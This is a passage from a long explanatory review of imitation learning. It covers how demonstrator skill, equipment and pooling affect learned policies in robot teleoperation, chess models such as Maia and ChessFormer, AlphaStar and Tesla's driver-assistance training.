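- **Controls:** Picking an item off the floor and placing it on a table behind the robot took 35.7 seconds when the hand controllers drove every part of the robot. It took 16.7 seconds when a headset steered the head and base and software moved the waist.
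- **Reach:** Across a vertical slice of space beside the shoulder, humanoid arms could reach 55% of positions, but on average could manage only 41% of tool angles. Arms mounted on a table reached 91% of positions and managed 75% of tool angles. An arm that cannot approach an object from the required angle forces the operator to reposition it.

The first two tests timed the operators, and the third analysed computer models of 25 robots. None involved training a policy on the resulting movements, so it is a reasonable inference from separate experiments that delays and awkward controls lead to detours in a policy.

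Experience changes the demonstrations too. In AgiBot's records, six operators went from about 180–400 successful items per hour to 790–1,030 over five to seven weeks, reaching roughly 2 to 4.5 times their initial rates. The team observes that novices tend to move one part of the robot at a time, while experienced operators overlap the movements. Better controls make overlapping possible, but operators still have to learn it, so the effects of equipment and experience are hard to separate.

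The same operator can be a much better demonstrator a month later, so an operator's name only partly indicates skill. One operator's learning curves in *Closing the Loop in Teleoperation* (2026) suggest that the speed of improvement may also depend on feedback. However, AgiBot's figures measure output, and the team did not compare policies trained on the operators' early and late recordings.

#### The same person with different equipment

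Li, Cui and Sadigh (2025), in *How to Train Your Robots?*, express the effect of equipment in a formula:

(s, a) ~ φₓ(π_H(s), ρ)

Here, s is the situation, a is the recorded action, and π_H is the person's own policy. ρ describes how the robot and its surroundings respond to an action, and φₓ is the influence of control device x. A joystick, for instance, makes straight lines easy, so its recordings contain more of them regardless of how the person would move by hand. A policy trained on a pool of demonstrators therefore learns from combinations of people and devices.

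Li and colleagues compared three ways of controlling a robot arm: guiding it by hand, using a virtual-reality controller and using a joystick-like device called a SpaceMouse. One person practised equally with all three and recorded 100 demonstrations per task with each. Guiding the arm by hand produced the best policies for opening a drawer and turning over a glass. It did worse for pressing a sanitiser pump, because the system recorded the arm's positions but not the force the person applied. The same demonstrator could therefore look good or bad depending on the device and the task.

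The software that translates an operator's arm movements into robot movements can also affect how well the trained policy performs. In *A Closed-Form Geometric Retargeting Solver for Upper Body Humanoid Robot Teleoperation* (2026), one expert recorded 50 demonstrations with each of two such programs. The policy trained on data from the paper's new program, which matches the directions of the operator's upper arm, forearm and hand, succeeded about three times as often as the other policy. The new program's demonstrations were smoother, but the paper does not establish that smoothness caused the difference.

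Some equipment faults enter the data without changing the operator's movements. The Maniformer team altered recorded joint angles to imitate robots with different zero positions. A policy trained on 100 clean demonstrations succeeded in 63.3% of attempts at a delicate test-tube task, and one trained on 25 clean and 75 altered demonstrations did about as well, at 66.7%. With no clean demonstrations, success fell to 26.7%. It was no better (20%) when the errors went in opposite directions and averaged zero.

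This is compatible with the idea that pooling cancels individual errors, because the errors were in what the policy observed, and averaging the demonstrators' actions cannot correct a misleading observation. The team had recorded each action as a change in angle, which a constant error does not affect.

#### Different people with the same equipment

For *Learning Where it Matters* (2026), Hausdörfer, Schwarz and colleagues had an experienced operator and a novice, who had only a couple of practice attempts, use the same robot. Each operator then made 100 attempts per task, and the researchers trained policies on the successful ones. The novice's demonstrations took 27 seconds on average, compared with 24 for the experienced operator, and varied more in speed and method.

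On a LEGO-stacking task, the policy trained on the experienced operator's demonstrations succeeded in 60% of attempts and the one trained on the novice's in 22%. On a task that required pushing a box into a tightly packed shelf, the rates were 38% and 34%, too close to tell apart with 50 trials each. The operators' own success rates did not predict the LEGO gap, since the novice failed 27 of 100 attempts at that task and the experienced operator failed 30. With only one person in each role, the difference may reflect personal style as well as experience, but the equipment cannot explain it.

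Longer paths can also come from the operator. In the mug experiment by Yamaguchi and colleagues, novices moved the simulated wrist 2.01 metres per demonstration and experts 1.55 metres, although both groups saw the same display. The novices' paths were about 30% longer, close to the 33% excess in AgiBot's detour demonstrations. Replacing the image of the hand with dots, which stopped it from blocking the view, left the novices' paths almost unchanged at 2.00 to 2.03 metres.

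Even operators with more than 100 hours of experience struggle to steer robot arms as fluently as they use their own hands, according to *DemoSpeedup* (2025). The paper attributes this to restricted views, the missing sense of touch, delay and the difference between human and robot bodies. Some of the slowness in robot data therefore comes from the equipment and is shared across operators, so hiring better ones would not remove it.

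## Chess and strategy-game models trained on players of a chosen rating

The robot studies each had only a few operators, so they could not easily separate the effect of skill from the habits of particular people. Online games offer far larger pools, and every player has a measured rating. On Lichess, a free chess website, a player's rating rises after a win and falls after a loss, and it changes more when the result is a surprise. The average rating is about 1,500. Under the standard Elo formula, a player rated 200 points above an opponent scores about 76% of the available points on average, and one 800 points above scores about 99%.

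In chess, researchers can also grade each action. An engine, a program that plays far better than any person, estimates the chance of winning after the move played and after the best move available. Researchers commonly call a move a blunder if its estimate is at least 10 percentage points lower than the best move's. In robomimic, by contrast, each operator had one of three labels, which applied to everything that person did.

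### Maia: a separate network for each rating band

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, used Lichess games to build Maia, a family of nine networks that each predict the moves of players at a different rating level. They grouped games between similarly rated players into 100-point bands, from 1100 to 1900, with both players in the same band, and trained one network on 12 million games from each. Each network learned by behavioural cloning to predict the human's move from the position and each side's last six moves.

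Maia's design comes from Leela Chess Zero, an engine that learned by playing against itself. Leela and other strong engines search, trying out possible moves and replies before choosing, while Maia takes its network's most probable move. Adding a small search lowered Maia's accuracy at predicting human moves by 5 to 10 percentage points, presumably because looking ahead reveals problems that the human players missed.

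The researchers tested every network on another 10,000 games from each rating band. They left out opening moves, which players often know by heart, and moves made with less than 30 seconds on the clock. Each network was most accurate for players near its own band. The 1100 network peaked at 50.8%, on players one band higher, and the 1900 network peaked at 52.9%, on its own band. The 1900 network's accuracy fell to 46% on 1100-rated players. No model could approach 100%, because equally rated players choose different moves in the same position, and the same player may choose differently on another day.

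Most of the networks were most accurate at predicting players rated slightly above the band they were trained on, possibly because stronger players are easier to predict. In *UniMaia*, Siu and Istead (2026) found that their chess model's accuracy generally rose with both players' ratings.

Weaker chess players evidently make characteristic mistakes, which a model has to learn from their games. Limiting how many moves ahead an engine looks, the usual way to make it beatable, does not make it play like a weaker human. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg tested 15 versions of the engine Stockfish limited in this way, which matched between 33 and 41% of human moves. Every version predicted strong players better than weak ones, and the strongest version was the best predictor of even fairly weak players.

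Most of Maia's predictions nevertheless did not depend on the rating band used for training. The networks trained on 1100-rated and 1900-rated players chose the same move in 65% of positions, although a 1900-rated player would almost always beat an 1100-rated one. Individual players at these ratings would agree less often, because they make one-off slips that a network avoids by choosing the most probable move. Avoiding these slips can also make a model stronger than the players it copies.

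### Maia-2: one network with the rating as an input

The nine networks were trained independently, so their predictions could change erratically from one rating level to the next. One network might predict the right move, the next a blunder, and the one after that the right move again. *Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) replaced them with a single network that takes the ratings of the player to move and the opponent as input.

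A network trained on everyone's games without ratings would learn the usual mixture of all the players. Skill conditioning adds the rating r to the formula:

π(a|s, r) = Σᵢ wᵢ(s, r) πᵢ(a|s)

Here, wᵢ(s, r) is player i's share of the moves that players rated r made in situation s. Changing r changes whose moves the network imitates, so the user can choose a level of play after training, but changing r cannot remove a habit that players of every rating share.

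Maia-2 first converts the board into eight sets of numbers, each describing some learned feature of the position. This stage does not use the ratings. The features then pass through two attention blocks, which control how much each feature influences the others. In an attention block, every feature produces a query and a key, and the influence is large where one feature's query matches another's key. Maia-2 sorts ratings into 11 groups, each with its own learned vector, and adds the two players' vectors to every query:

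Q* = Q + (e₁ ⊕ e₂)W*

Q is the query from the board alone, e₁ and e₂ are the vectors for the player and the opponent, ⊕ joins vectors end to end, and W* is a learned matrix that converts the result to the right size. The model can therefore combine features of the same position differently at different ratings. The same output layer then turns the result into a score for every move, whatever the rating.

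Averaged over three skill groups, Maia-2 predicted 53.3% of moves correctly, compared with 51.4% for the best single Maia network. This comparison overstates Maia-2's advantage, because the single Maia network was trained on one skill level but is tested on all of them. Choosing the best of the three tested Maia networks for each group raises the Maia average to 52.4% and reduces Maia-2's gain to about 0.8 points. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) also reports a small gap on a different set of games, with 52.0% for Maia-2 and 51.6% for the Maia network closest to each player's rating.

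The improvement in consistency was much larger. Tang and colleagues found that the probability of the correct move rose steadily with rating in 27% of positions for Maia-2 and about 1% for Maia. Changing the opponent's rating altered Maia-2's predicted move in at most 6% of positions, and changing the player's own rating altered it in at most 22%. Maia's 1100 and 1300 networks disagreed about as often (21%), although they were only 200 points apart. The two comparisons used different test positions, but this suggests that many of the disagreements between Maia's networks came from training them separately rather than from differences in skill.

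### What a rating leaves out

Maia-3, the successor that Monroe and colleagues introduced in 2026, predicts 57.1% of moves on the test where Maia-2 scored 52.0%. It represents a rating k as a blend of two learned vectors, one for the weakest possible play and one for engine-level play:

e = γ·e_weak + (1 − γ)·e_strong, where γ = (5000 − k)/5000

A 1500-rated player is therefore 70% "weak" and 30% "strong". Most Lichess players have ratings in the middle of the range, so the researchers resampled the games during training to give every skill level equal weight.

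Unlike Maia-2, Maia-3 also receives the seven previous positions. Earlier moves appear to have a large effect on human choices. *Otter* (2026), which describes another human-like chess model, reports that including the last 20 moves raised accuracy by 5.24 points over a version that used only the current position. Tang and colleagues had left history out of Maia-2 because the current position contains nearly everything that matters for choosing a good move, and they expected history to have little effect on human choices.

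Earlier moves can reveal a player's plan and also give clues about who is playing. In *Policies of Multiple Skill Levels for Better Strength Estimation in Games*, Kuboki, Ogawa and colleagues (2025) sorted Go players into 11 rank groups with 80% accuracy from the moves of ten games. BC-RNN's half-second of memory may have helped it learn from mixed pools of robot operators for a similar reason.

People with the same rating also have different styles. According to *Matilda* (2026), earlier researchers made Maia 4 to 5 points more accurate by training it further on one person's games. This took at least 5,000 games, and with about 1,000, the ordinary Maia was often better than the personalized one.

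A rating label is also unreliable outside the range of ratings in the pool. Siu and Istead kept a strong Leela network fixed and trained additional layers that adjust its moves according to a written prompt, such as a request for a certain rating. When prompted for ratings far below any in the training games, the model partly reverted to stronger moves. They attribute this to the strong underlying network, since Lichess had a minimum rating of 600 and the training data therefore contained no weaker players.

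### What Maia-2 encodes when it imitates weak players

Maia-2 makes worse moves when its rating input is low. It might no longer represent the threats and opportunities on the board, or it might still represent them but have them influence its choice differently. Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish these explanations in *Playing Dumb*.

One study collected 1.15 million positions in which Maia-2 blunders at the lowest rating setting, then makes a single switch to the best move as the rating increases. The study then varied only the rating, which was the same for both players, so any change in the network's internal activity came from the rating.

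#### Reading chess concepts from the network

The researchers defined 172 concepts that a program can check from the board alone. Of these, 128 concern whether a piece on a particular square has more attackers than defenders. The others include forks (one piece attacking two or more valuable pieces), pins, and danger to the king. In 93.6% of the positions, Maia-2's strong move dealt with at least one concept that its weak move did not.

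For each concept, Jiao and colleagues trained linear probes, simple classifiers that predict from the network's internal activity whether the concept is present. Half of the examples contained the concept, so guessing would be 50% accurate. The probes averaged 96.0% accuracy after the first attention block and 95.9% after the second. For a typical concept, the standard deviation of accuracy across the 11 settings was only 0.57 percentage points. Probes trained at the highest setting were still about 93% accurate at the lowest, so the network represented the concepts in much the same way at both settings.

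This is good evidence that Maia-2 can still detect threats when it imitates a beginner. The architecture makes the result less surprising, because the network processes the board before the ratings enter, and each attention block adds to the existing information instead of replacing it. The probed concepts describe only the current position, so the probes do not test whether the model still plans several moves ahead at low rating settings. In the original Maia-2 paper, Tang and colleagues probed for Stockfish's overall evaluation of middle-game positions, a broader judgement than whether a piece is under attack. Those probes did become more accurate as the rating setting rose.

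#### Recovering the stronger moves

Jiao and colleagues next tested whether the network's activity at low settings could support better moves. They retrained only the output layer, which holds 8.2% of the network's parameters, to choose the best move at every setting. They trained a separate output layer for each of the 71 concepts with enough suitable positions.

The researchers also tried a method that left the network's weights unchanged. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the first one's internal activity into many separate features, to find the features most closely associated with each concept. They then amplified these features and compared the effect with that of amplifying random ones. The table gives the percentage of new positions in which Maia-2 chose the best move.

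| Rating setting | Original Maia-2 | Random features amplified | Relevant features amplified | Output layer retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1200 | 14.4 | 16.3 | 42.7 | 82.8 |
| 1200–1399 | 44.3 | 45.6 | 57.3 | 85.4 |
| 1400–1599 | 62.1 | 62.9 | 69.8 | 87.0 |
| 1600–1799 | 77.9 | 78.1 | 81.9 | 88.3 |
| 1800–1999 | 89.4 | 89.4 | 90.7 | 91.2 |

The researchers selected positions in which Maia-2 always blunders at the lowest setting, so the 14.4% is not its normal accuracy at low ratings. An output layer trained only on activity from the highest setting did almost as well in the lowest band, at 80.0%. What the layer learned from Maia-2's strong play therefore also worked on the activity behind its weak play.

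These results support the view that Maia-2 imitates weak players while encoding much of the information needed for stronger play. One network has to predict the moves of both beginners and experts, which it can do more efficiently by analysing the board once and letting the rating change how the analysis affects the move. Encoding what experts notice would be less useful for a network trained only on 1100-rated players, but the study did not test one.

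The retrained layers had an easier task, however, because each was trained and tested on positions in which the best move dealt with one particular concept. A layer could learn to prioritize that concept without working out which of several threats mattered most. On positions chosen for other concepts, the retrained layers did worse on average than the original at every setting from 1200 up. Jiao and colleagues read this as a sign that the recovery is specific to each concept. It also means that they did not produce a single output layer that makes Maia-2 play well in general.

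The difference between weak and strong play must begin in the attention blocks, where the rating enters the model. The output layer comes later, is the same at every setting, and receives no rating. Retraining it succeeds because the new layer compensates for the earlier difference, so that success does not show that the weakness arises in the output layer. Jiao and colleagues also distinguish what an intervention can recover from where the original mechanism is.

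When a model is conditioned on skill, weak behaviour is a poor guide to what it has learned. For example, Jiao and colleagues note that a simulated student may make a beginner's mistakes even though its knowledge differs from a beginner's. They suggest testing a model's abilities in several settings, but they did not examine whether language models work in the same way.

### AlphaStar: choosing stronger players for the pool

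Another way to control the skill of an imitation-learned agent is to choose whose games it learns from. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes how DeepMind did this in the first stage of training AlphaStar, its agent for the real-time strategy game StarCraft II. Two players gather resources, build armies and fight, each controlling one of three races with different units.

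AlphaStar first learned from 971,000 recorded games by players rated above 3500, the top 22%. It then trained further on 16,000 games won by players rated above 6200. In matches where both sides played the Protoss race, this second step raised its win rate against StarCraft II's built-in "Elite" opponent from 87% to 96%.

After both steps, the agents for the three races had ratings of 3947, 3607 and 3544. They were better than about 84% of human players but roughly 2,500 points below the players whose wins they had copied in the second step. A StarCraft game involves thousands of actions, so compounding error is one likely reason for the gap. AlphaStar reached its final ratings, between 5835 and 6275, after a long period of reinforcement learning in which versions of the agent played one another.

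Vinyals and colleagues also labelled the games by strategy. During training, the network usually received a summary of what the player had built, including the first 20 buildings and units in order, which let it keep different plans separate.

In *AlphaStar Unplugged*, Mathieu, Ozair and colleagues (2023) tested the choice of players more directly, using a larger set of games and an improved network. They measured win rates against another built-in opponent, called "very hard". Each game provides two recordings, one from each player's side.

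| Recordings used for training | Number of recordings | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| All from players above 3500 | 2,776,466 | 84% |
| All from players above 6000 | 64,894 | 65% |
| Only wins by players above 6000 | 32,447 | 51% |
| All above 3500, then only wins above 6200 | 2,776,466, then 21,836 | 89% |

Training only on the best players, those rated above 6000, made the agent much worse, probably because they supplied only 2.3% of the recordings. In a separate test, a tenth of the full dataset worked nearly as well as all of it, but smaller amounts significantly hurt performance. If training ran for the usual 10 billion steps, the network went through the top players' games about 120 times, compared with about three times for the full set, which would make it more likely to memorise particular games. The comparison therefore does not show that strong players are worse demonstrators than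 average ones for the same number of games.

Training on the broad pool and then the narrow one gave the best result, which fits the evidence from robots that quality matters most in the final stage of training. Mathieu and colleagues had already conditioned their network on skill, giving it each player's rating during training and setting the rating to the maximum when the agents played. Finishing on the narrow pool still added 5 points to the win rate, so the network had not learned everything it could from the strongest players' games through rating conditioning alone. Some of that gain may have come from keeping only the wins, and each figure in the table comes from a single training run.

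## Chess models that play better than everyone they learned from

AlphaStar's developers improved their agent by finishing its imitation training on the best players' games. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) instead removed the stronger players from the pool and tested whether a model could outplay everyone who remained.

The training games came from a set of about a billion played on Lichess in 2023. ChessFormer 1000 learned only from games between players rated up to 1000. Two other models used caps of 1300 and 1500. Each model is a transformer, the type of network behind chatbots, and has 50 million parameters. It reads a game as text, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", and learns to predict the next character. It never receives the board, the rules or the players' ratings.

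To rate the models, Zhang and colleagues had each one play 300 games against three levels of Stockfish. They had measured Stockfish's rating at those levels in games against the Maia networks on Lichess. If a model failed five times to produce a legal move, it lost the game.

ChessFormer 1000 and ChessFormer 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500 when they almost always chose the most probable continuation, but they did not exceed their caps when they chose in proportion to the learned probabilities. ChessFormer 1500 did not exceed its cap under either setting.

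The paper also gives a rating of about 1450 for ChessFormer 1000, but even a 450-point lead means an expected score of about 93% under the Elo formula. The models played only against Stockfish, so their ratings only indirectly show how they would do against people. That could matter for ChessFormer 1300's lead of about 200 points, but it is unlikely to account for a lead of 450.

### Why a faithful copy cannot beat its best demonstrator

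Zhang and colleagues define "transcendence" as a model earning a higher average reward than its best demonstrator. In chess, the reward for a move can be the chance of winning after it. They prove that a model that copies the data faithfully cannot achieve transcendence if every demonstrator supplies an equal share of the data in every situation.

With unlimited data, the copy follows the mixture formula, in which each of the k demonstrators now has a weight of 1/k. A policy that chooses at random between moves earns the average of those moves' rewards, weighted by how often it plays each one. Averaging the policies therefore averages their rewards:

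R(copy) = (1/k) Σᵢ R(πᵢ) ≤ maxᵢ R(πᵢ)

If three players have average rewards of 0.50, 0.55 and 0.60, a model that imitates all three equally has an average reward of 0.55. It can match the best player only if all three are equally good.

The proof treats each position separately and assumes that every player chooses a move in all of them. In a real game, one bad move changes all the later positions, and each player sees only some of the possible ones. The assumption that players supply equal shares of the data matters most, because without it a copy can beat its best demonstrator with no change in temperature, if whoever is better in each position supplies more of the data for it.

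### How a low temperature turns copying into a vote

A model's temperature, τ, controls how strongly it favours its most probable actions. The usual method raises every probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to 1:

π_τ(a|s) = π(a|s)^(1/τ) / Σ_b π(b|s)^(1/τ)

A temperature of 1 leaves the learned probabilities unchanged. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of the most likely action approaches 1. Zhang and colleagues used temperatures from 0.001 to 1.5.

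Suppose three players who contribute equally to the training data face the same position. Each finds the best move 40% of the time and otherwise makes a mistake that the other two never make. The table shows how often, as a percentage, each player and each version of the model that imitates them chooses each move.

| Move | Player A | Player B | Player C | Copy, τ = 1 | Copy, τ = 0.5 | Copy, τ near 0 |
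|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best move | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 57 | 100 |
| A's mistake | 60 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 14 | 0 |
| B's mistake | 0 | 60 | 0 | 20 | 14 | 0 |
| C's mistake | 0 | 0 | 60 | 20 | 14 | 0 |

The faithful copy plays no better than any of the players. At a temperature near zero, the copy always plays the best move, although every player misses it more than half the time. The result is the same as if the players had voted and the best move had won with 40% of the votes, against 20% for each mistake.

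In a blog post also called *Transcendence*, Zhang and Malach (2024) compare this to a beginner who plays whichever move an auditorium full of 1000-rated players shouts loudest. They got the idea from Maia because its network for players rated 1100 to 1200 plays at about 1500. Maia's developers, Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues, had already described the same effect in *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine*, where they compare playing one of their networks to playing a committee.

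Comparing the model to a vote slightly understates its performance. If the three players in the table each named one move and drew lots to settle ties, they would choose the best move only about 50% of the time. The model does better because it has learned how often each move occurs over many games, which is like polling the same players repeatedly.

Voting does not help if the model learns from player A alone. A's favourite move in this position is a mistake, so a low-temperature copy of A makes that mistake every time. But a single demonstrator can be enough if the mistakes are scattered, so that no particular mistake is more common than the best move. Zhang and colleagues prove that a low-temperature copy beats a player who usually knows the right move but sometimes picks one at random.

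Lowering the temperature also amplifies bad habits that most of the pool shares, such as the robot operators' needlessly high lift. If 70% of drivers roll through a stop sign and 30% stop, a faithful copy rolls through 70% of the time. At a temperature of 0.5 it does so 84% of the time, and near zero it does so every time.

The paper's term "majority vote" is a little misleading, because a move, even a bad one, wins if it gets more votes than any other. Suppose 30% of players make the same tempting mistake and the other 70% divide equally among four good moves. Each good move gets 17.5% of the votes, so the mistake wins, and its frequency rises from 30% among the players to 100% in the model.

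ChessFormer writes moves one character at a time, so it picks the most probable next character rather than the most probable move. If 45% of the pool would move a certain pawn, 30% would make one knight move and 25% would make another, the most probable first character is N, for knight. The model would then make a knight move even though the pawn move was the most popular.

### Where the extra strength comes from

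Zhang and colleagues examined 100 games that ChessFormer 1000 played at near-zero temperature against the weakest of the three Stockfish levels. For each of its moves, they sampled 100 alternatives at a temperature of 1 and used Stockfish to estimate the chance of winning after each. The table compares three temperatures in the same positions.

| Temperature | Average chance of winning | Stockfish's best move chosen | One of Stockfish's top five chosen |
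|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 37.8% | 22.6% | 56.3% |
| 0.75 | 38.8% | 25.1% | 60.4% |
| 0.001 | 40.0% | 29.6% | 66.9% |

Lowering the temperature to near zero gained only about 2 percentage points per move on average, with little change in most positions and more than 5 points in some. This fits how weak players tend to lose, by playing reasonably until they blunder at a critical moment. If different players blunder at different moments, choosing the most common move avoids most of the blunders.

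Even then, the model chose Stockfish's best move less than a third of the time. Its advantage over its demonstrators seems to come mostly from avoiding bad moves rather than finding the best ones.

### Does the gain depend on a varied pool?

ChessFormer 1500 learned from the strongest players of the three models, but it did not play better than the best of those players. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes extra random mistakes, whereas a 1500-rated player does not resemble an error-prone 2000-rated one. The mistakes that stronger players still make may be common to most of them, such as missing the same deep tactic.

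As evidence, the researchers measured how varied the moves were in each pool, using normalised entropy:

H(s) = −Σₐ p(a|s) log₂ p(a|s) / log₂ n(s)

Here, p(a|s) is the share of players who chose move a in position s, and n(s) is the number of legal moves. The entropy is 0 if everyone plays the same move and 1 if their choices are spread evenly over all legal moves. Average entropy fell as the pool's cap rose from 1000 to 1300 to 1500.

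This measurement only works for positions that many people have faced. Zhang and colleagues sampled a million games from each pool and kept only the positions with more than 100 recorded moves, about 3,000 per pool. Most positions between about move 16 and the endgame occur only once, so the measurement leaves out most of the middle game, where many decisive blunders probably happen.

Entropy also measures disagreement, which is not the same as independent error. A pool split evenly between two excellent openings has fairly high entropy but no mistakes to cancel. Stronger players would agree more often simply because more of them find the best move. So the falling entropy is compatible with the explanation but does not establish it.

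Alternatively, all three models may have had roughly the same ceiling. A small network that plays from text, without the board as input, might not get much beyond 1500 whoever it learned from. Training the same network on games by players rated up to 2000 would help distinguish the two explanations.

A small test of Maia gives some independent support for the idea that voting helps weaker pools more. In *Testing Maia's Puzzle Performance*, the Lichess blogger jk_182 gave 20,552 puzzles to the networks trained on players rated around 1100, 1500 and 1900. Counting only complete solutions, the networks' puzzle ratings were 1336, 1362 and 1363, a range of 27 points compared with 800 between the pools. Puzzles test only one part of chess, however, and the ratings of the networks' Lichess accounts differed by more than 27 points, though by less than 200.

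Zhang and colleagues varied diversity directly in a simple simulation. Five artificial demonstrators each used a differently distorted version of the correct rule to sort random data into ten classes. The model beat the best of them when the distortions were large and the temperature was low. Because the distortions were independent by design, the result confirms the mathematics but doesn't show how independent human mistakes are.

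### Denoising, selection and generalisation

Voting is only one way for a model to outperform its demonstrators. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calls voting "denoising" and distinguishes it from selection, in which the model follows whichever demonstrator knows the subject, and generalisation, in which it combines what different demonstrators know.

They tested all three by inventing a world of about 25,000 fictional people, places and other entities, linked by 54,500 facts. Simulated experts wrote short paragraphs about it, getting some facts right and others wrong. The researchers trained language models on these paragraphs and had them complete statements of fact. Because the world was fictional, the models could not have learned the answers anywhere else.

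**Denoising.** Each simulated expert knew only 20% of the facts and held independently generated false beliefs about the rest. With 100 experts, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly at a temperature of zero. At a temperature of 1, its accuracy stayed close to the experts' 20%. On a typical question, about 20 experts give the right answer and the other 80 give many different wrong ones, so the right answer is usually the most common. Abreu and colleagues acknowledge that assuming independent errors is optimistic, since people who don't know a subject often share misconceptions.

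**Selection** works when people write more about what they know, which gives the better demonstrator in each situation more weight in the mixture. Suppose a lawyer answers 90% of legal questions and 30% of medical questions correctly, and a doctor does the opposite. On an even mix of questions, each scores 60%. If they write equal amounts of text on both subjects, a faithful copy also scores 60%. If each writes 90% of the text in their own field, the copy scores 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 30% = 84% in both fields, at a temperature of 1 and without voting.

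For two demonstrators a and b, Abreu and colleagues prove that a faithful copy can beat both only if

E[(r_a − r_b)(g_a − g_b)] > 0

where r is each one's expected reward on a question, g is each one's share of the data on it, and E is the average over the test questions. In other words, the person who supplies more of the data on a question must tend to be the one who answers it better.

In the experiment, each expert knew only 1% or 10% of the facts, concentrated in certain topics. With enough experts, the model's accuracy was nearly perfect, and it improved as the experts kept more strictly to the topics they knew. But the simulation appears to draw each expert's false beliefs separately, so voting may have contributed.

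The weights can also favour the wrong people. Cunningham (2023) points out in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans* that a model trained to predict typical answers will discuss water like a hydrologist but astrology like an astrologer. If the lawyer and the doctor each wrote mostly about the other's field, the copy would score only 36%. Robot data can have the same problem, because slow operators supply most of the training steps in the difficult parts of a task.

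In the generalisation setting, no single expert knows the answer. For example, one expert might know who wrote a film and another might know which award that writer won, but neither knows which award the film's writer won. The model was trained on 80,000 examples of such two-step facts, each fully known to one expert, and then had to combine facts from different experts.

The model answered 34% of the new questions correctly, compared with 20% for guessing the most common answer of the right type. Rewording the single facts in more varied ways raised the score to 37%. Letting the model write down the intermediate step, the writer's name, raised it to more than 60%. Abreu and colleagues note that writing the step down turns the problem into selection, because for each half, some expert knows it.

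The model recalled single facts almost perfectly, so its difficulty was in combining them. The researchers theorise that networks tend towards simple solutions, and that a network will learn to combine facts once doing so takes less storage than memorising every two-step example. If so, 80,000 examples should have been enough for a world of 54,500 facts, unless the ability to combine facts itself takes a lot of storage. The low score suggests that real networks do not follow this rule very closely.

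### What exceeding the pool means

Cunningham defines four grades of "superhuman" performance. The weakest is making smaller errors than people make on average. The second is beating the crowd's averaged answer, and the third is beating the best individual. The most demanding is beating whoever is best at each question, on every question. The third and fourth are easy to confuse in chess, where one rating sums up a player's whole game.

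ChessFormer 1000 beat the best individual in its pool. Voting cannot achieve the most demanding grade in a familiar position, because the move with the most votes is one that some of the players already choose. Cunningham argues that reaching that grade would take something more, such as combining different people's knowledge, spotting patterns that people miss, or using knowledge that people apply but cannot state.

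The essay *When AIs outperform the experts that train them, is that AGI?* treats the chess result as evidence about groups, not as a step towards general machine intelligence. The model extracts what the players know collectively, much as the average of many guesses at the weight of an ox tends to be more accurate than the individual guesses. This works only if the players' mistakes are not strongly correlated.

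Zhang and colleagues largely agree. They write that removing errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions a human expert could not, and that they have not shown new abstract reasoning. The paper's definition of "transcendence" is narrower than the word suggests.

That leaves open whether imitation training could produce abilities that nobody in the pool has. Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, argues that predicting people can require knowing more than they do. For example, anyone can multiply two large primes and write down the product followed by the primes. To predict the primes from the product, a model would have to factor it, which is much harder. Similarly, someone who can predict exactly which mistakes another person will make is not necessarily as prone to making them.

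Commenters objected to the essay's claim that the prediction task is harder than "being an actual human" because it compares a training task with a level of ability. One of the main critics still accepted the narrower point that training to predict text keeps rewarding improvement beyond the human level. But rewarding an ability does not guarantee that a network will acquire it. Yudkowsky, for example, does not expect the models to factor large numbers.

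*How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?* applies the argument to the astronomer Tycho Brahe, who recorded the positions of the planets without discovering the laws of their motion. A model trained to predict Brahe's next entry would do better if it learned those laws.

Brahe's journal records what Mars did as well as what Brahe did, so it contains information about the planets that Brahe never understood. A record of weak players' chess moves, by contrast, contains mostly their choices. The Brahe argument is therefore more convincing for text that reports events and measurements than for recordings of what demonstrators did.

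A model might also be able to do better than everyone it learned from without showing it. Cunningham suggests that a model asked where Venus will be on a certain date might answer as people of the time would, but might do better if it had to complete a sentence reporting where Venus was observed. Maia-2 is a partial parallel because it still detects threats when it imitates players who overlook them. However, it also learned from strong players, so it doesn't show that a model can discover what everyone in its pool missed.

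The evidence on planets is discouraging so far. Language models trained on orbital paths failed to apply Newton's mechanics, according to a note to the Brahe example. Another note covers AI systems that have begun to do original mathematics. Developers now train those systems with reinforcement learning as well as human text, so their results do not show how far prediction alone can go.

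## Cars that learn drivers' habits at stop signs and speed limits

Drivers often break the same rule in the same place. Many slow down at a stop sign without fully stopping, or keep up with traffic that is over the speed limit. A chess model can cancel its demonstrators' blunders because different players blunder at different moments, but pooling more drivers does not cancel a habit they share, and low-temperature sampling amplifies it.

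Tesla's driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised) (FSD), is an example of this on public roads. It steers, accelerates and brakes by itself, while a human driver supervises and remains responsible. Tesla trained it on its customers' driving, and regulators in the United States and Europe have examined how it handles stop signs and speed limits. Most of the public evidence about its training comes from remarks by Tesla's staff and regulatory filings, not controlled experiments.

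### Choosing which driving to copy

For years, Tesla's software followed rules that engineers had written, such as stopping at a red light and staying between the lane markings. Greenspun (2023), a blogger who quotes at length from a biography of Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, reports that Tesla then began to add a neural network that chose the car's path by imitating what people had done in similar situations. By early 2023, the project had analysed 10 million frames of video from customers' cars. The network worked poorly until it had learned from at least a million video clips, and it became very good after about 1.5 million.

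Shroff, who worked on the project, told the biographer that Tesla used only recordings of people who had handled a situation well. Human graders, many of them in Buffalo, New York, assessed the clips, and Musk told them to look for what "a five-star Uber driver would do". Because Tesla selected individual clips, rather than selecting people by rating as AlphaStar's developers had, a customer's careful left turn could enter the training data while the same person's impatient one stayed out.

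How much grading changes the data depends on how common a behaviour is to begin with. Let p(a) be the share of clips in which the driver takes action a, and g(a) the fraction of those clips that the graders keep. After grading, the share becomes:

p′(a) = g(a)p(a) / Σ_b g(b)p(b)

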